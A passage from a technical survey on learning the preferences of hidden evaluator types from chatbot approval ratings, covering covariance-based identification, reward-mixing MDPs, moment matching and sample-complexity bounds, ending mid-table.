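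Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2017), in *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers*, prove a corresponding result about estimating workers' skills without knowing the correct answers to their tasks. They draw a graph with a line between any two workers who did a task in common, and show that the skills are identifiable if and only if the graph is connected and contains a loop with an odd number of lines. They also show that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the estimates to reduce the error, can succeed with roughly one observed pair per worker. For 100 replies, about 100 well-chosen pairs out of a possible 4,950 could therefore be enough, if the covariances are exact and none is zero.

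A graph may also consist of several separate pieces. *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* (2019) shows that the skills can still be recovered if none of the pieces is bipartite. For evaluator types, this condition determines the sizes of the half-differences but leaves some signs undetermined. Suppose some evaluators rate only replies about grief and others rate only replies about politics. The learner can separate two types within each topic, but it cannot tell whether the type that prefers faith-based comfort also prefers conservative answers. The type labels can be swapped independently in each piece, and only swapping them in all pieces together is harmless, so three separate pieces would leave four different pairs of reward functions. Kwon and colleagues likewise sort items into groups within which choosing one sign fixes all the others.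 Having the same evaluators rate one reply from each topic would connect the two pieces if the types disagree on both replies, but this is not always possible in sequential problems.

### Asking the same question twice

A developer can measure a diagonal entry directly by asking the same evaluator the same question twice. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this identifies τ, the persistent disagreement between types. They code the answers as +1 and −1, which works equally well for comparisons and yes/no ratings.

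Let m be the average response of an evaluator's type. Given the type, an evaluator's two answers are independent and each has average m, so their expected product is m². Over the whole population, the expected product is the average of m². Subtracting μ², the square of the overall average, gives the covariance of the two answers, which equals τ, the variance of m between types. This holds for any number of types in any proportions. For two types in equal proportions, τ = (p1 − p2)², so the missing diagonal entry p−(x)² is τ/4.

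The identity can also be written using only rates of disagreement. If answers are coded as +1 or −1, two answers differ with probability (1 − E)/2, where E is the expected value of their product. E is μ² for answers from two different people and μ² + τ for two answers from the same person. The probability of disagreement is therefore τ/2 higher between two people than between two answers from one person.

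For x1 in the example, two randomly chosen people disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. A type 1 evaluator gives two different answers with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and a type 2 evaluator with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, for an average of 0.30. The gap between 0.48 and 0.30 is 0.18, so τ is 0.36 and the half-difference is √0.36 / 2 = 0.3.

In the graph of replies, a repeated question acts as an odd loop of length one. If evaluators rate only x1 and x2, repeating x1 shows that |p−(x1)| = 0.3, and dividing the covariance of −0.09 by 0.3 gives p−(x2) = −0.3. In any connected graph, repeating one question on which the types disagree is enough to determine |p−| for every reply. But repeated questions alone would not show how the signs of p− on different replies are related, so the learner still needs pairs of different replies.

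The second answer must also be independent of the first once the type is given. People who remember their first answer may repeat it. If everyone did so for x1, the learner would calculate τ = 0.96. The error would be visible because τ can be at most 0.64 for two equally common types with an average approval of 0.6. A weaker memory effect could inflate τ without producing an impossible value.

However, repeats do not reveal missing preferences. When Saravanan and colleagues added repeats to their simulation, the rule for choosing a treatment could detect persistent disagreement but still failed to distinguish missing preferences from noise. Its choices were reliable only when some evaluators could also abstain.

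### Moods and rating styles that look like types

An evaluator's mood can affect all their answers, which breaks the assumption that answers are independent given the type. Suppose everyone has the same reward function and approves the three replies at rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6 on average. Half of the evaluators are in a good mood, which raises all their approval rates by 0.1, and the other half are in a bad mood, which lowers them by 0.1. Every covariance is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the three-item formula gives half-differences of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The learner finds a generous type and a grudging type, and the model fits perfectly, even though all the evaluators have the same reward function.

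If there are real types as well, and moods are equally common in both, the covariances from types and moods add. Adding the same moods to the two types in the example changes the covariances from −0.09, 0.03 and −0.03 to −0.08, 0.04 and −0.02. The formula then gives half-differences of (0.4, −0.2, 0.1) and approval rates of (1.0, 0.3, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.5). Four of the six rates are wrong by 0.1, but the signs are consistent and every rate is between 0 and 1. A population with these wrong rates and no moods would give each combination of three answers exactly as often as this one does, so no test on these replies could reveal the mistake.

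A fourth reply makes a test possible. If type is the only thing that makes an evaluator's answers correlated, then

u12 · u34 = u13 · u24 = u14 · u23,

because each expression is the product of all four half-differences. Suppose the fourth reply has a half-difference of −0.2. Without moods, all three products are 0.0018. With moods they are 0.0008, 0.0028 and 0.0010, which shows that something other than two types is at work.

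Parisi and colleagues prove a related result about a "cartel", a group of classifiers that work together towards an answer other than the correct one. The cartel raises the rank of the off-diagonal covariances from one to two. A learner with many replies can therefore fill in the diagonal and look for a second large eigenvalue, which could come from a mood or from a third type of evaluator. Its absence doesn't prove that the types reflect different values, because the population that differs only in mood also has no second large eigenvalue.

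Pairing answers that the same person gave on different days can help the learner separate moods from types. If the person's moods on those days are unrelated, mood no longer contributes to the covariance, but type still does. The learner is most likely to mistake mood for type when both answers come from a single conversation, although such pairs are usually the easiest to collect.

A lasting rating style is harder to remove because it stays the same from day to day. Strict and lenient people with the same tastes count as two types in the model because their approval rates differ. Saravanan and colleagues similarly warn that τ may reflect not only different values but also stable differences in how people apply a rubric or understand the task. The signs of the half-differences offer a clue, because leniency pushes them all in the same direction, whereas disagreement about content usually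 produces a mixture, as in (0.3, −0.3, 0.1). But the signs could also all match because one type dislikes most of what the chatbot writes, and approval ratings alone cannot distinguish such people from strict raters.

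## Learning when the system must choose what to show

The covariance method needs the same evaluator to rate two replies. In a survey, the developer decides which replies to pair, but in a conversation each reply affects what the person writes next, so some pairs rarely occur and others never do. The system therefore has to plan which ratings to collect, and its final policy has to work while the evaluator's type is still unknown. Kwon and colleagues solve this problem for two equally common types of evaluator.

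### The reward-mixing MDP

The reward-mixing MDP divides the data into episodes of H steps. An episode could be one conversation. At each step the system is in one of S states, which might describe the topic of the latest message, and takes one of A actions, such as sending a certain kind of reply. The evaluator approves (a reward of 1) or does not (a reward of 0). The episode then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action.

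A single evaluator gives all the ratings in an episode. The evaluator's type is hidden, and the two types are equally common. Both types have the same transition probabilities and differ only in their rewards. A move is a state together with an action taken in it. For example, a faith-based reply to a message about a loss is one move, and a faith-based reply to a message about football is another. The approval rates p1(x) and p2(x) now apply to moves instead of replies.

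A policy may use everything that has happened so far in the episode, including the ratings. The aim is to maximise the expected number of approvals per episode, averaged over the two types. A policy is ε-optimal if this average is within ε of the highest any policy can achieve, and the learner must find such a policy with high probability.

### Why average rewards are not enough

Suppose an episode has three steps and only one state, and the system chooses among replies a, b and c each time:

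| Reply | p1 | p2 | p+ | p− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Reply c has the highest average reward, and always sending it earns an average of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 approvals. Sending reply a first earns an average of 0.5, but the rating is strong evidence about the evaluator's type. An evaluator who approves a is of type 1 with probability 0.9, and one who rejects it is of type 2 with probability 0.9. If the system sends a twice more after an approval, or b twice after a rejection, each later reply has a 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 chance of approval. The average total is then 0.5 + 0.82 + 0.82 = 2.14 approvals.

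The system can do slightly better by using the second rating too. If the evaluator rejects the second reply, the two types are equally likely again, and c is the best choice for the last step. Choosing c then raises the total to about 2.16, the most that any policy can earn here. A system that knew the type from the start would earn 2.7.

In another population, everyone approves a and b half the time and c 60% of the time. The average rewards are the same as before, but the first rating carries no information. Trying a first and using its rating to choose what to send next earns only 1.5, and always sending c is best. The average rewards alone are therefore not enough to choose between these policies.

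*Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022) studies the single-state case, known as the latent multi-armed bandit. Even in this case, there are too many policies to test each one. A policy for the three-step example specifies one reply for the first step, one for each of the two ratings at the second, and one for each of the four rating histories at the third. That makes 3⁷ = 2,187 policies, and with ten steps there would be 3¹⁰²³.

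### Collecting ratings of pairs

If episodes were long enough to reveal each evaluator's type, the learner could sort evaluators by type and study each group separately. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) states that this requires episodes much longer than SA steps. The 2021 algorithm is designed for short episodes. It collects ratings of pairs of moves, fits two reward functions to those ratings, and computes the best policy for the fitted model.

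For the first stage, Kwon and colleagues add a small memory to the decision problem, with two slots that are empty at the start of each episode. At each step, the system picks an action and decides whether to save the current move in the next empty slot. At the end of the episode, the learner multiplies the ratings of the two saved moves and updates its running average for that pair. This average estimates E[ri · rj], from which the learner obtains the covariance. Because the memory is part of the state, getting two moves into one episode means reaching a certain state, so Kwon and colleagues can adapt existing methods for exploring MDPs.

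During exploration, the system ignores approvals and maximises a bonus for new information. Saving a pair it has already saved n times earns a bonus proportional to 1/√n, with a cap of 1. Rarely tried moves earn a similar bonus, because the learner must also estimate the transition probabilities. The system adds up these bonuses by working backwards from the last step, so it may go through several uninformative steps to reach a pair it has seldom seen. If only one path leads from grief to politics, the system follows it often at first and less often as the counts for the pairs along that path grow.

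Exploration stops when no plan has an expected total bonus above a fixed threshold. Once the learner knows the transition probabilities well, a pair adds to this total only its bonus multiplied by the chance of reaching it. A pair that the system can reach in at most one episode in 1,000 adds at most 0.001, even if the learner has never observed it, and an impossible pair adds nothing. Kwon and colleagues (2022) compare this with a simpler scheme that targets each combination of moves in turn. The simpler scheme wastes many episodes on combinations that are hard to reach, and for pairs the number of episodes it needs would grow as (SA)⁴ instead of (SA)².

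In exploratory episodes, the system chooses replies for what it can learn from them, and some of the replies people receive will be poor. The theoretical guarantee covers the number of episodes but not the approvals lost in them. The 2021 paper leaves to future work an algorithm that keeps these losses small while it learns.

### Fitting the two reward functions

In the three-step example, the system can send a twice in one episode, so the learner can also measure the diagonal entry p−(a)². The true covariance is 0.16 for a with a and for b with b, −0.16 for a with b, and zero for every pair that includes c. Suppose the learner estimates these values correctly, with a margin of error of ±0.02.

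The linear program works with the logarithms l(x) = log|p−(x)|. Each pair of moves supplies one or two constraints:

- The sum l(xi) + l(xj) is at most the logarithm of the largest absolute value in the confidence interval. The interval for a and b runs from −0.18 to −0.14, so l(a) + l(b) is at most log 0.18.
- If the interval excludes zero, the sum is also at least the logarithm of the smallest absolute value, which is log 0.14 for a and b.

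The interval for c with c runs from −0.02 to 0.02 and gives only an upper limit. A pair the learner has never observed has an unlimited interval and gives no constraint. The average reward sets another upper limit on each l(x), and a very low floor keeps l(x) finite, since zero has no logarithm.

Among the solutions that meet all the constraints, the program picks the one with the smallest sum of l(x). In the example, it gives a and b half-differences of magnitude √0.14 ≈ 0.37 and c a half-difference of nearly zero.

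In the 2-satisfiability problem that determines the signs, each variable represents whether a move's half-difference is positive. The interval for a and b is entirely negative, so exactly one of the two has a positive half-difference. This is written as two clauses, one requiring that at least one is positive and the other that at least one is not. If the learner assumes that a's half-difference is positive, it concludes that type 1 approves a with probability 0.87 and b with probability 0.13, and that these probabilities are swapped for type 2.

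A misprint in constraint (7) could mislead anyone implementing the method. The fitted product of half-differences should match the estimate of E[ri · rj] minus the product of the average rewards, but both the preprint and the version that Kwon and colleagues published at NeurIPS have a plus sign instead of the minus. For a and b, the correct calculation is 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16. The printed formula gives 0.34, which is impossible because the product of two half-differences cannot exceed 0.25. The full linear program in the appendix has the correct sign, so the mistake does not affect the results. The exploration pseudocode also mistakenly omits the division by n in the running average.

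### Planning with the fitted model

With two types, the system can summarise earlier ratings in one number, the probability that the evaluator is of type 1. An approval of x multiplies the odds of type 1 by p1(x)/p2(x), and a rejection multiplies them by (1 − p1(x))/(1 − p2(x)). The states visited in the episode give no further evidence, because both types share the same transition probabilities. Standard planning methods for partially observable problems can then find a near-optimal policy for the fitted model in time polynomial in S, A, H and 1/ε.

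In the example, the fitted half-differences of a and b are about 0.03 too small. This error doesn't change the best policy, which is still to try a, choose the second reply based on the evaluator's response, and use c for the last step if the evaluator rejects the second reply. The policy chosen from the fitted model therefore still receives the full 2.16 approvals in the real population.

### When the true rewards cannot be recovered

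Suppose reply x1 suits only the first message of a conversation and x2 only the second. The system sends x1 and then chooses between x2 and a neutral reply that both types approve 60% of the time. No episode can contain x1 or x2 twice, so the learner is in the same position as when evaluators rated only these two replies. It finds the average approval rates of x1 and x2, 0.6 and 0.5, and their covariance, −0.09, but many different populations would produce these numbers.

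In all of these populations, 21% of evaluators would approve both x1 and x2. An evaluator who approves x1 therefore approves x2 with probability 0.21/0.6 = 0.35, and one who rejects x1 approves x2 with probability 0.29/0.4 = 0.725. The system should send the neutral reply after an approval and x2 after a rejection. This policy gets 1.25 approvals on average, compared with 1.20 for always sending the neutral reply second. The learner can find this policy without knowing which population is real.

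The table shows how many approvals this policy earns from each type in three of the possible populations:

| Type 1 approves x1, x2 | Type 2 approves x1, x2 | Approvals from type 1 | Approvals from type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.80 | 1.46 | 1.04 | 1.25 |
| 1.00, 0.275 | 0.20, 0.725 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| 0.78, 0.00 | 0.42, 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The policy might serve both types equally well, or it might serve type 1 almost twice as well as type 2. A developer who cares only about the average can ignore the difference, but these data are not enough to determine what each type values or to make sure that neither is badly served.

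Unreachable pairs can also leave signs undetermined, as happened when one group of evaluators rated the replies about grief and another rated the replies about politics. If no episode covers both topics, the best policy does not depend on how the types match across them. The match would matter if people returned for a second conversation and the system remembered their earlier ratings.

### Why the policy is still near-optimal

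In an ordinary MDP, a learner can safely ignore states that no policy can reach. Kwon and colleagues extend this idea to pairs of moves. Their proof compares the probabilities of trajectories, which are complete sequences of states, actions and ratings. If the true and fitted models give trajectories nearly the same probabilities under every policy, then each policy earns nearly the same number of approvals in both. The best policy for the fitted model is therefore nearly the best for the true one.

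Take a trajectory with moves x1, x2 and x3. The probability that the evaluator approves all three is

½ · p1(x1) · p1(x2) · p1(x3) + ½ · p2(x1) · p2(x2) · p2(x3).

As in the calculation for pairs, every term with an odd number of half-differences cancels. This leaves

p+(x1) · p+(x2) · p+(x3) + p+(x1) · u23 + p+(x2) · u13 + p+(x3) · u12,

where uij is again the covariance. The same cancellation happens in longer trajectories and for other combinations of ratings, so the probability always depends only on averages and covariances. Any two moves in a trajectory clearly can occur in one episode, which means that with unlimited data the learner would know every covariance it needs. The covariances that it can never measure do not affect the probability of any possible trajectory.

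With limited data, the proof must also show that small errors do not build up. A move is distinguishable if its half-difference exceeds a certain size, and the proof treats trajectories with at least three such moves separately from the rest.

When there are three or more half-differences, the three-item formula recovers each with a small error, except possibly the largest. The error bound for the largest is multiplied by its ratio to the second largest. If the half-differences are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the bound for the first is four times the bound for the others. The extra error matters little because the largest half-difference affects the trajectory's probability only when multiplied by one of the smaller ones.

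When a trajectory has at most two moves with large disagreements, the fitted half-differences may be badly wrong, as they could be for x1 and x2 in the conversation example. But the trajectory's probability depends almost entirely on the averages and one covariance, and the fitted model matches both. This requires that the fitted model not introduce large disagreements on other moves in the trajectory, which the linear program helps to prevent by favoring small half-differences.

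Some pairs will still have far fewer observations than others. The proof sorts trajectories into levels by how often the learner has observed their pairs. Levels with fewer observations have larger errors, but exploration continued until no policy could reach them often. From one level to the next, the error bound doubles and the bound on the chance of reaching the level falls by at least half. Each level therefore adds little to the total error, and the number of levels grows only logarithmically with H/ε.

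### How many episodes are needed

Let δ be the smallest non-zero size of the half-difference over all moves. The main theorem states that, with high probability, the algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy after at most

C · H⁶ · S²A(H + A) / (ε² · max(δ, ε/H²)²)

episodes, multiplied by some logarithmic factors, where C is a constant. If there are at least as many actions as steps, the bound grows with the numbers of states and actions as S²A², so doubling the number of states multiplies it by four.

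The effect of ε on the bound depends on δ. If the types differ clearly wherever they differ, halving ε multiplies the bound by four. If δ is below ε/H², the bound grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies it by 16, because the proof relies partly on recovering the rewards themselves. Making the types even more alike does not raise the bound further. The threshold for ending exploration also depends on δ, which a developer will rarely know in advance. Setting δ to zero is safe, but exploration then lasts as long as it would for nearly identical types.

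The bound is very conservative. For the a, b and c example with ε = 0.1, it gives about 8 million episodes, before including the constant and logarithmic factors. Yet about 350 episodes containing both a and b are enough to estimate their covariance to within ±0.02 with 95% confidence. The bound is so large because the theorem has to cover every reward-mixing MDP of a given size, including those in which important pairs are hard to reach.

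Kwon and colleagues also prove that some problems need on the order of S²A²/ε² episodes, whatever the algorithm. Their hard case has two steps and two types of evaluator. At the first step, one type approves a special action with probability ½ + √ε and the other with probability ½ − √ε. Two special actions at the second step have the same pair of approval rates, but each type favours a different one. Evaluators approve all the other actions half the time. The best policy takes the special first action, then the second-step action favoured by whichever type the first rating makes more likely. It receives 1 + 2ε approvals on average, while a policy that never combines the right actions averages exactly 1.

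Every action has an average reward of ½, so single ratings don't help the learner find the special actions. Combining a special action with an ordinary one doesn't help either, because the two ratings are still independent coin tosses. The learner therefore has to test actions in pairs. With 100 actions at each step, there are 10,000 pairs, and only two of them produce correlated ratings. If ε = 0.01, the two ratings for such a pair agree 52% (or 48%) of the time instead of 50%. This difference takes about 2,500 episodes to reach two standard errors, so testing every pair to this standard would take 25 million episodes. If the evaluators' types were known, the learner could test each action separately, and about 20,000 episodes would be enough by the same rough standard.

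The upper and lower bounds scale the same way with S and A when there are at least as many actions as steps, but they scale differently with ε. Kwon and colleagues (2022) remove this difference for two equally common types by lowering the upper bound to order 1/ε², and they extend the method to more types.

### Assumptions and later work

Both bounds treat each state and action as separate, so the learner cannot use the similarity between two replies. A real chatbot has far too many possible conversations and replies for this. A developer could sort conversations into 50 states and replies into 10 kinds, which would make S²A² 250,000. With ε = 0.1, the lower bound is then on the order of 25 million episodes, which is far too many for a survey, though perhaps not for a widely used chatbot.

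The assumption of shared dynamics is also questionable for conversations, since religious users may be more likely to mention their church. Suppose the two types are equally common, and 40% of type 1 conversations and 10% of type 2 conversations reach such a message. Then 80% of the conversations that reach it are with type 1 users, so the formulas for equal shares no longer apply. This percentage can also change with the system's policy.

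*RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) proved that when dynamics may differ between types, some problems with S states and A actions need on the order of (SA)ᴹ episodes for M types, or (SA)² for two. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (Kwon, Mannor and colleagues, 2024) gave the first algorithm for this general case that avoids needing exponentially more data as episodes get longer. The algorithm keeps every model that fits the data reasonably well and looks for a policy on which two of them make different predictions. It collects new episodes by switching between such policies partway through each episode, sometimes with a random action at the switch, and discards models that no longer fit. When the remaining models agree closely enough, it returns the best policy for one of them. For two types, the number of episodes in the guarantee grows at least as fast as S¹⁸A¹², so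 the result is mainly a proof that learning is possible in principle.

The assumption of yes/no ratings is the easiest to relax, because the 2022 method by Kwon and colleagues already allows any finite set of reward values, such as star ratings. The assumption of equal shares matters more, because with unequal shares, reversing the signs of all the half-differences does more than swap the labels. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) studies a related planning problem in which the environments are known but an adversary chooses how likely each one is. It shows that when the dynamics are deterministic, a hidden mixture of environments still has an optimal policy with a reasonably short description.

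A developer may also know something about an evaluator before the conversation starts. *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (2023) models this knowledge as an observation that the system receives before the first step and can use throughout the episode. In the a, b and c example, if a user profile identified the type correctly 80% of the time, the system could open with the likely favourite. That reply would earn an average of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 approvals at the first step, more than c does, so the system would no longer have to give up any reward to learn the type.

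## Unequal shares and more than two types

When the two types are equally common, averages and covariances are enough to recover both reward functions. But a developer will rarely know that the shares are equal. If the type share w is unknown, pairs of ratings are not enough, and the learner needs at least three replies rated by the same evaluator.

### What pairs of ratings leave open

With unequal shares it is easier to work with the full difference, δi = p1(xi) − p2(xi), which is twice the half-difference. Write ai for the average reward of xi. Type 1's approval rate is then ai + (1 − w)δi, and type 2's is ai − wδi. Multiplying each type's departures from the average for two replies, and weighting by the shares, gives the covariance:

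uij = w(1 − w)² · δiδj + (1 − w)w² · δiδj = w(1 − w) · δiδj.

Kwon and colleagues point out that unequal shares change only the factor w(1 − w), which is ¼ when the shares are equal. The three-item formula still works, but it returns the scaled difference si = √(w(1 − w)) · δi, up to a common sign. Without w, a learner cannot undo the scaling. Two equally common types that disagree mildly can produce the same covariances as a large majority and a small minority that disagree strongly.

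Two yes/no ratings have four possible combinations, whose frequencies add up to one, so the data provide three independent numbers. That is two fewer than the five unknowns, which are the share and four approval rates. Three ratings have eight combinations and provide seven numbers, which matches the number of unknowns, now the share and six approval rates. The seven numbers are three averages, three covariances, and the fraction of evaluators who approve all three replies.

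### How the third moment reveals the share

The third central moment is the average product of an evaluator's three departures from the average:

tijk = w(1 − w)³ · δiδjδk − (1 − w)w³ · δiδjδk = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w) · δiδjδk.

The minus sign appears because type 2's departures are −wδi, and multiplying three of them keeps the minus sign. With equal shares the two terms cancel. The learner can compute tijk by taking the fraction of evaluators who approve all three replies and subtracting ai · aj · ak, ai · ujk, aj · uik and ak · uij.

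Dividing t123 by the product of the three scaled differences removes the δs and leaves a number that depends only on the share:

κ = t123 / (s1s2s3) = (1 − 2w) / √(w(1 − w)).

Solving for w gives w = ½ · (1 − κ/√(4 + κ²)). *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* derives an equivalent formula for classifiers, where the share corresponds to the fraction of questions whose correct answer is yes.

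Suppose type 1 makes up 30% of evaluators:

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| p2 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Average reward | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| δ | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.30 |

The covariances are u12 = −0.0525, u13 = 0.0315 and u23 = −0.0315, and the three-item formula gives scaled differences of about (0.229, −0.229, 0.137). A learner that assumed equal shares would then report approval rates of (0.78, 0.32, 0.53) for one type and (0.32, 0.78, 0.25) for the other. These rates reproduce every average and covariance, but they are wrong by up to 0.12. They also imply that 9.75% of evaluators approve all three replies, when the real figure is 9.12%.

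From the real figure, the learner gets t123 = −0.0063. The product of the scaled differences is −0.0072, so the ratio κ is 0.873 and w is 0.3. Dividing the scaled differences by √0.21 gives (0.5, −0.5, 0.3), and the formulas for the two approval rates then give the first two rows of the table.

### Why the sign now matters

Now suppose the developer knows that the shares are 30% and 70%, perhaps from a survey, and collects only pairs of ratings. Reversing the signs of all the differences leaves the averages and covariances unchanged, as before. With equal shares this only exchanged the names of the types, but here it produces a different population:

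| | 30% type approves x1, x2, x3 | 70% type approves x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|
| Real population | 0.90, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.70, 0.30 |
| Signs reversed | 0.20, 0.90, 0.18 | 0.70, 0.40, 0.48 |

A developer who wanted to please the majority but got the sign wrong would send x1, which the real majority approves only 40% of the time. The third moment shows which sign is correct, because it is −0.0063 in the real population and +0.0063 in the reversed one. When the learner also estimates w, it can start from either sign. If it starts from the wrong one, κ becomes negative and the estimated share becomes 0.7, so the learner finds the same two types with their names swapped.

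Third moments are small and take more data to measure than covariances. In the example, the covariance of x1 and x2 reaches two standard errors with about 85 evaluators, while the third moment takes about 1,500. Kwon and colleagues estimate that the number of three-way samples needed to determine the sign grows as the inverse square of w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)δ³, where δ is the smallest difference that counts. At w = 0.49, the same three replies would require about 400,000 evaluators. But the wrong sign does little harm when the shares are so close, because it changes each type's approval rates by only |1 − 2w| times the difference, a change of at most 0.01 here.

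Unequal shares also have an advantage, because they let the learner match types across topics that no evaluator rated together, such as grief and politics. If type 1 makes up 30% of the evaluators on each topic, three suitable replies per topic reveal which reward function belongs to the minority, and the learner can attribute both minority functions to type 1.

### Estimating the share from real ratings

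With more than three replies, different triples give different estimates of κ. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* uses least squares to find the κ that best fits all the triples. The error in the estimated share shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, and no method could improve on that rate, even with access to the hidden labels. A second method tries many values of w, computes the approval rates each implies, and keeps the value that makes the full set of answers most likely. This method was more accurate in simulations with ten classifiers, but its guarantee requires all of an evaluator's answers to be independent given the type, whereas the first method requires this only for each set of three.

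The approach does not depend on yes/no answers. *Unsupervised Evaluation and Weighted Aggregation of Ranked Predictions* (2018) applies the same relation between second and third moments to prediction methods that rank items.

For sequential problems, Kwon and colleagues suggest a cruder approach. The learner tries values of w from 0 to 1 in small steps, fits a model for each, runs each model's best policy on real users and keeps the policy that earns the most reward. This finds a good policy but can't distinguish between two values of w that lead to equally good policies.

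All these estimates rely on the independence assumption, and a recent application suggests that it can fail badly. *FUSE* (2026) examines language-model verifiers, which judge whether another model's answer is correct. An ensemble weighted by the moment-based accuracy estimates did worse than an unweighted one in 7 of 10 settings, probably because the verifiers make related mistakes. Moods can have a similar effect on evaluators' answers, so a bad mood shared by 10% of otherwise identical people would look like a minority type with a 10% share.

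### Counting with M types

With M types and n replies per evaluator, the model has Mn + M − 1 unknowns (Mn approval rates and M − 1 free shares), and the data give 2ⁿ − 1 equations. Ten types therefore need at least seven replies per evaluator, because six replies give only 63 equations for 69 unknowns.

Having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution. Allman and colleagues describe a case, found by the statistician Leo Goodman, with three types and four yes/no items. It has 14 unknowns and 15 equations, but the distributions the model can produce form a set with only 13 dimensions. At least one combination of the unknowns therefore has no effect on the data, and infinitely many populations fit.

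Collecting more replies from each evaluator solves this problem. Allman and colleagues prove that the number of yes/no items needed for generic identifiability grows only as the base-2 logarithm of the number of types. According to *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions* (Gordon, Jahn and colleagues, 2023), guaranteed identifiability of M types requires 2M − 1 items, and that number is sufficient if the types differ on the items. Ten types therefore require 19 ratings from each evaluator.

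With two types and known shares, the averages and covariances leave only a sign undetermined. With three types, the learner can rotate the reward functions around their average by any angle that keeps the approval rates between 0 and 1, without changing the covariances. The learner therefore needs higher moments even when the shares are known.

### Why moments up to order 2M − 1 are enough

The moment of a set of replies is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluator approves all of them, and its order is the number of replies in the set. Moment matching means looking for a population whose moments agree with the measured ones. The method requires knowing the order at which matching can stop.

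*Beyond the Low-Degree Algorithm* (Chen and Moitra, 2018) gives a result for mixtures of product distributions, the statistical term for hidden types with independent answers. If two populations have M types each and the same moments up to order 2M − 1, they cannot be told apart from ratings of distinct replies, however many are collected.

The proof is short. Take one population with types A and B and another with types C and D, and suppose that they agree up to order three. Choose any four replies, write z1, z2, z3 and z4 for a type's approval rates, and consider the product

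(z1 − A1)(z2 − B2)(z3 − C3)(z4 − D4),

where A1 is type A's approval rate for the first reply, B2 is type B's for the second, and so on. The product is zero for all four types, because each type makes one of the factors zero. Its average is therefore zero in both populations. Multiplying out the brackets gives z1z2z3z4 and a number of shorter terms, whose averages are moments of order three or lower. The populations agree on all of these, so they must also agree on the average of z1z2z3z4, which is the fourth-order moment. Repeating the argument with an extra reply covers order five, then six, and so on. With M types in each population, the product needs 2M factors, so agreement up to order 2M − 1 is enough.

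In general, statistics below order three are not enough to distinguish the populations. Suppose that in one population 25% of evaluators approve every reply with probability 0.2 and the rest with probability 0.6. In another, 75% approve every reply with probability 0.4 and the rest with probability 0.8. Both populations approve half of all replies, and in both, 28% of evaluators approve both replies in any given pair. They first differ at order three, where 16.4% of the first population and 17.6% of the second approve all three replies.

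Chen and Moitra give a similar construction for any number of types, in which the evidence distinguishing two populations can be very faint. For example, suppose twenty approval rates are spaced evenly from 0 to 1 and assigned alternately to two populations of ten types each. With suitable shares, the populations agree on every moment up to order 18 and differ by about two parts in ten trillion at order 19.

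The theorem concerns the distribution of answers, and Goodman's example shows that several sets of reward functions can share one distribution. *Source Identification for Mixtures of Product Distributions* (Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that recovers the types themselves from approximate moments when the population is identifiable. Its running time grows as 2^O(M²) · n^O(M).

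### The EM² algorithm

Kwon and colleagues (2022) build on Chen and Moitra's result to extend their own two-type exploration method to M types with unknown shares. Their algorithm, EM², is short for "Estimate and Match Moments" and is unrelated to expectation–maximisation, a common way of fitting mixtures that is usually abbreviated EM.

The algorithm first sets d to 2M − 1 or to the episode length H, whichever is smaller. An episode with H ratings can reveal nothing about moments of a higher order than H. It then proceeds in three steps:

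1. Explore. The system explores as in the two-type method, but with sets of d moves instead of pairs, and records how often each combination of ratings occurs.
2. Match. The learner searches for any model with M types whose moments all lie within the margins of error.
3. Plan. The system adopts the best policy for that model.

As in the two-type case, the fitted model need not match the true one, as long as every policy produces nearly the same distribution of episodes in both. Kwon and colleagues prove that this holds when the two models have nearly equal moments on well-explored moves. For the first rating in an episode, they find the type, in either model, that is least likely to give it. They then split each type's probability of giving that rating into this minimum and an excess. The minimum is the same for all types, so the rating carries no information in that part of the comparison,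 which reduces to a shorter episode. The excess is zero for the least likely type, so that type drops out of the other part. Each step therefore removes a rating or a type, until the comparison becomes trivial.

The number of episodes in the guarantee is at most

C · (SA)ᵈ / ε² · poly(d, H, Z)ᵈ,

multiplied by logarithmic factors. Here Z is the number of possible rating values, and "poly" stands for some polynomial. The earlier example of 50 states and 10 kinds of reply makes SA equal to 500:

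| Types | d, in long episodes | (SA)ᵈ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, known to be equally common | 2 | 250,000 |
| 2, shares unknown | 3 | 125 million |
| 3 | 5 | 3 × 10¹³ |
| 10 | 19 | 2 × 10⁵¹ |

The first row is smaller because, with two equal types, the averages and covariances already determine the third moments. Kwon and colleagues think a similar shortcut may exist for two types with unknown shares, but they leave it to future work.

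The matching step is also hard to compute. The two-type method used a linear program, but nobody has an efficient way to do this step for M types, and trying every candidate could take time exponential in SA. EM² therefore gives a theoretical result about how much data a learner needs, but developers could not run it on a problem of realistic size.

### Must the cost grow so fast?

Part of the growth is unavoidable. Consider an episode with three steps and one special reply at each step. Four equally common types respond to the special replies as follows, and everyone approves all other replies half the time:

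| Type | First special reply | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| B | Approves | Rejects | Rejects |
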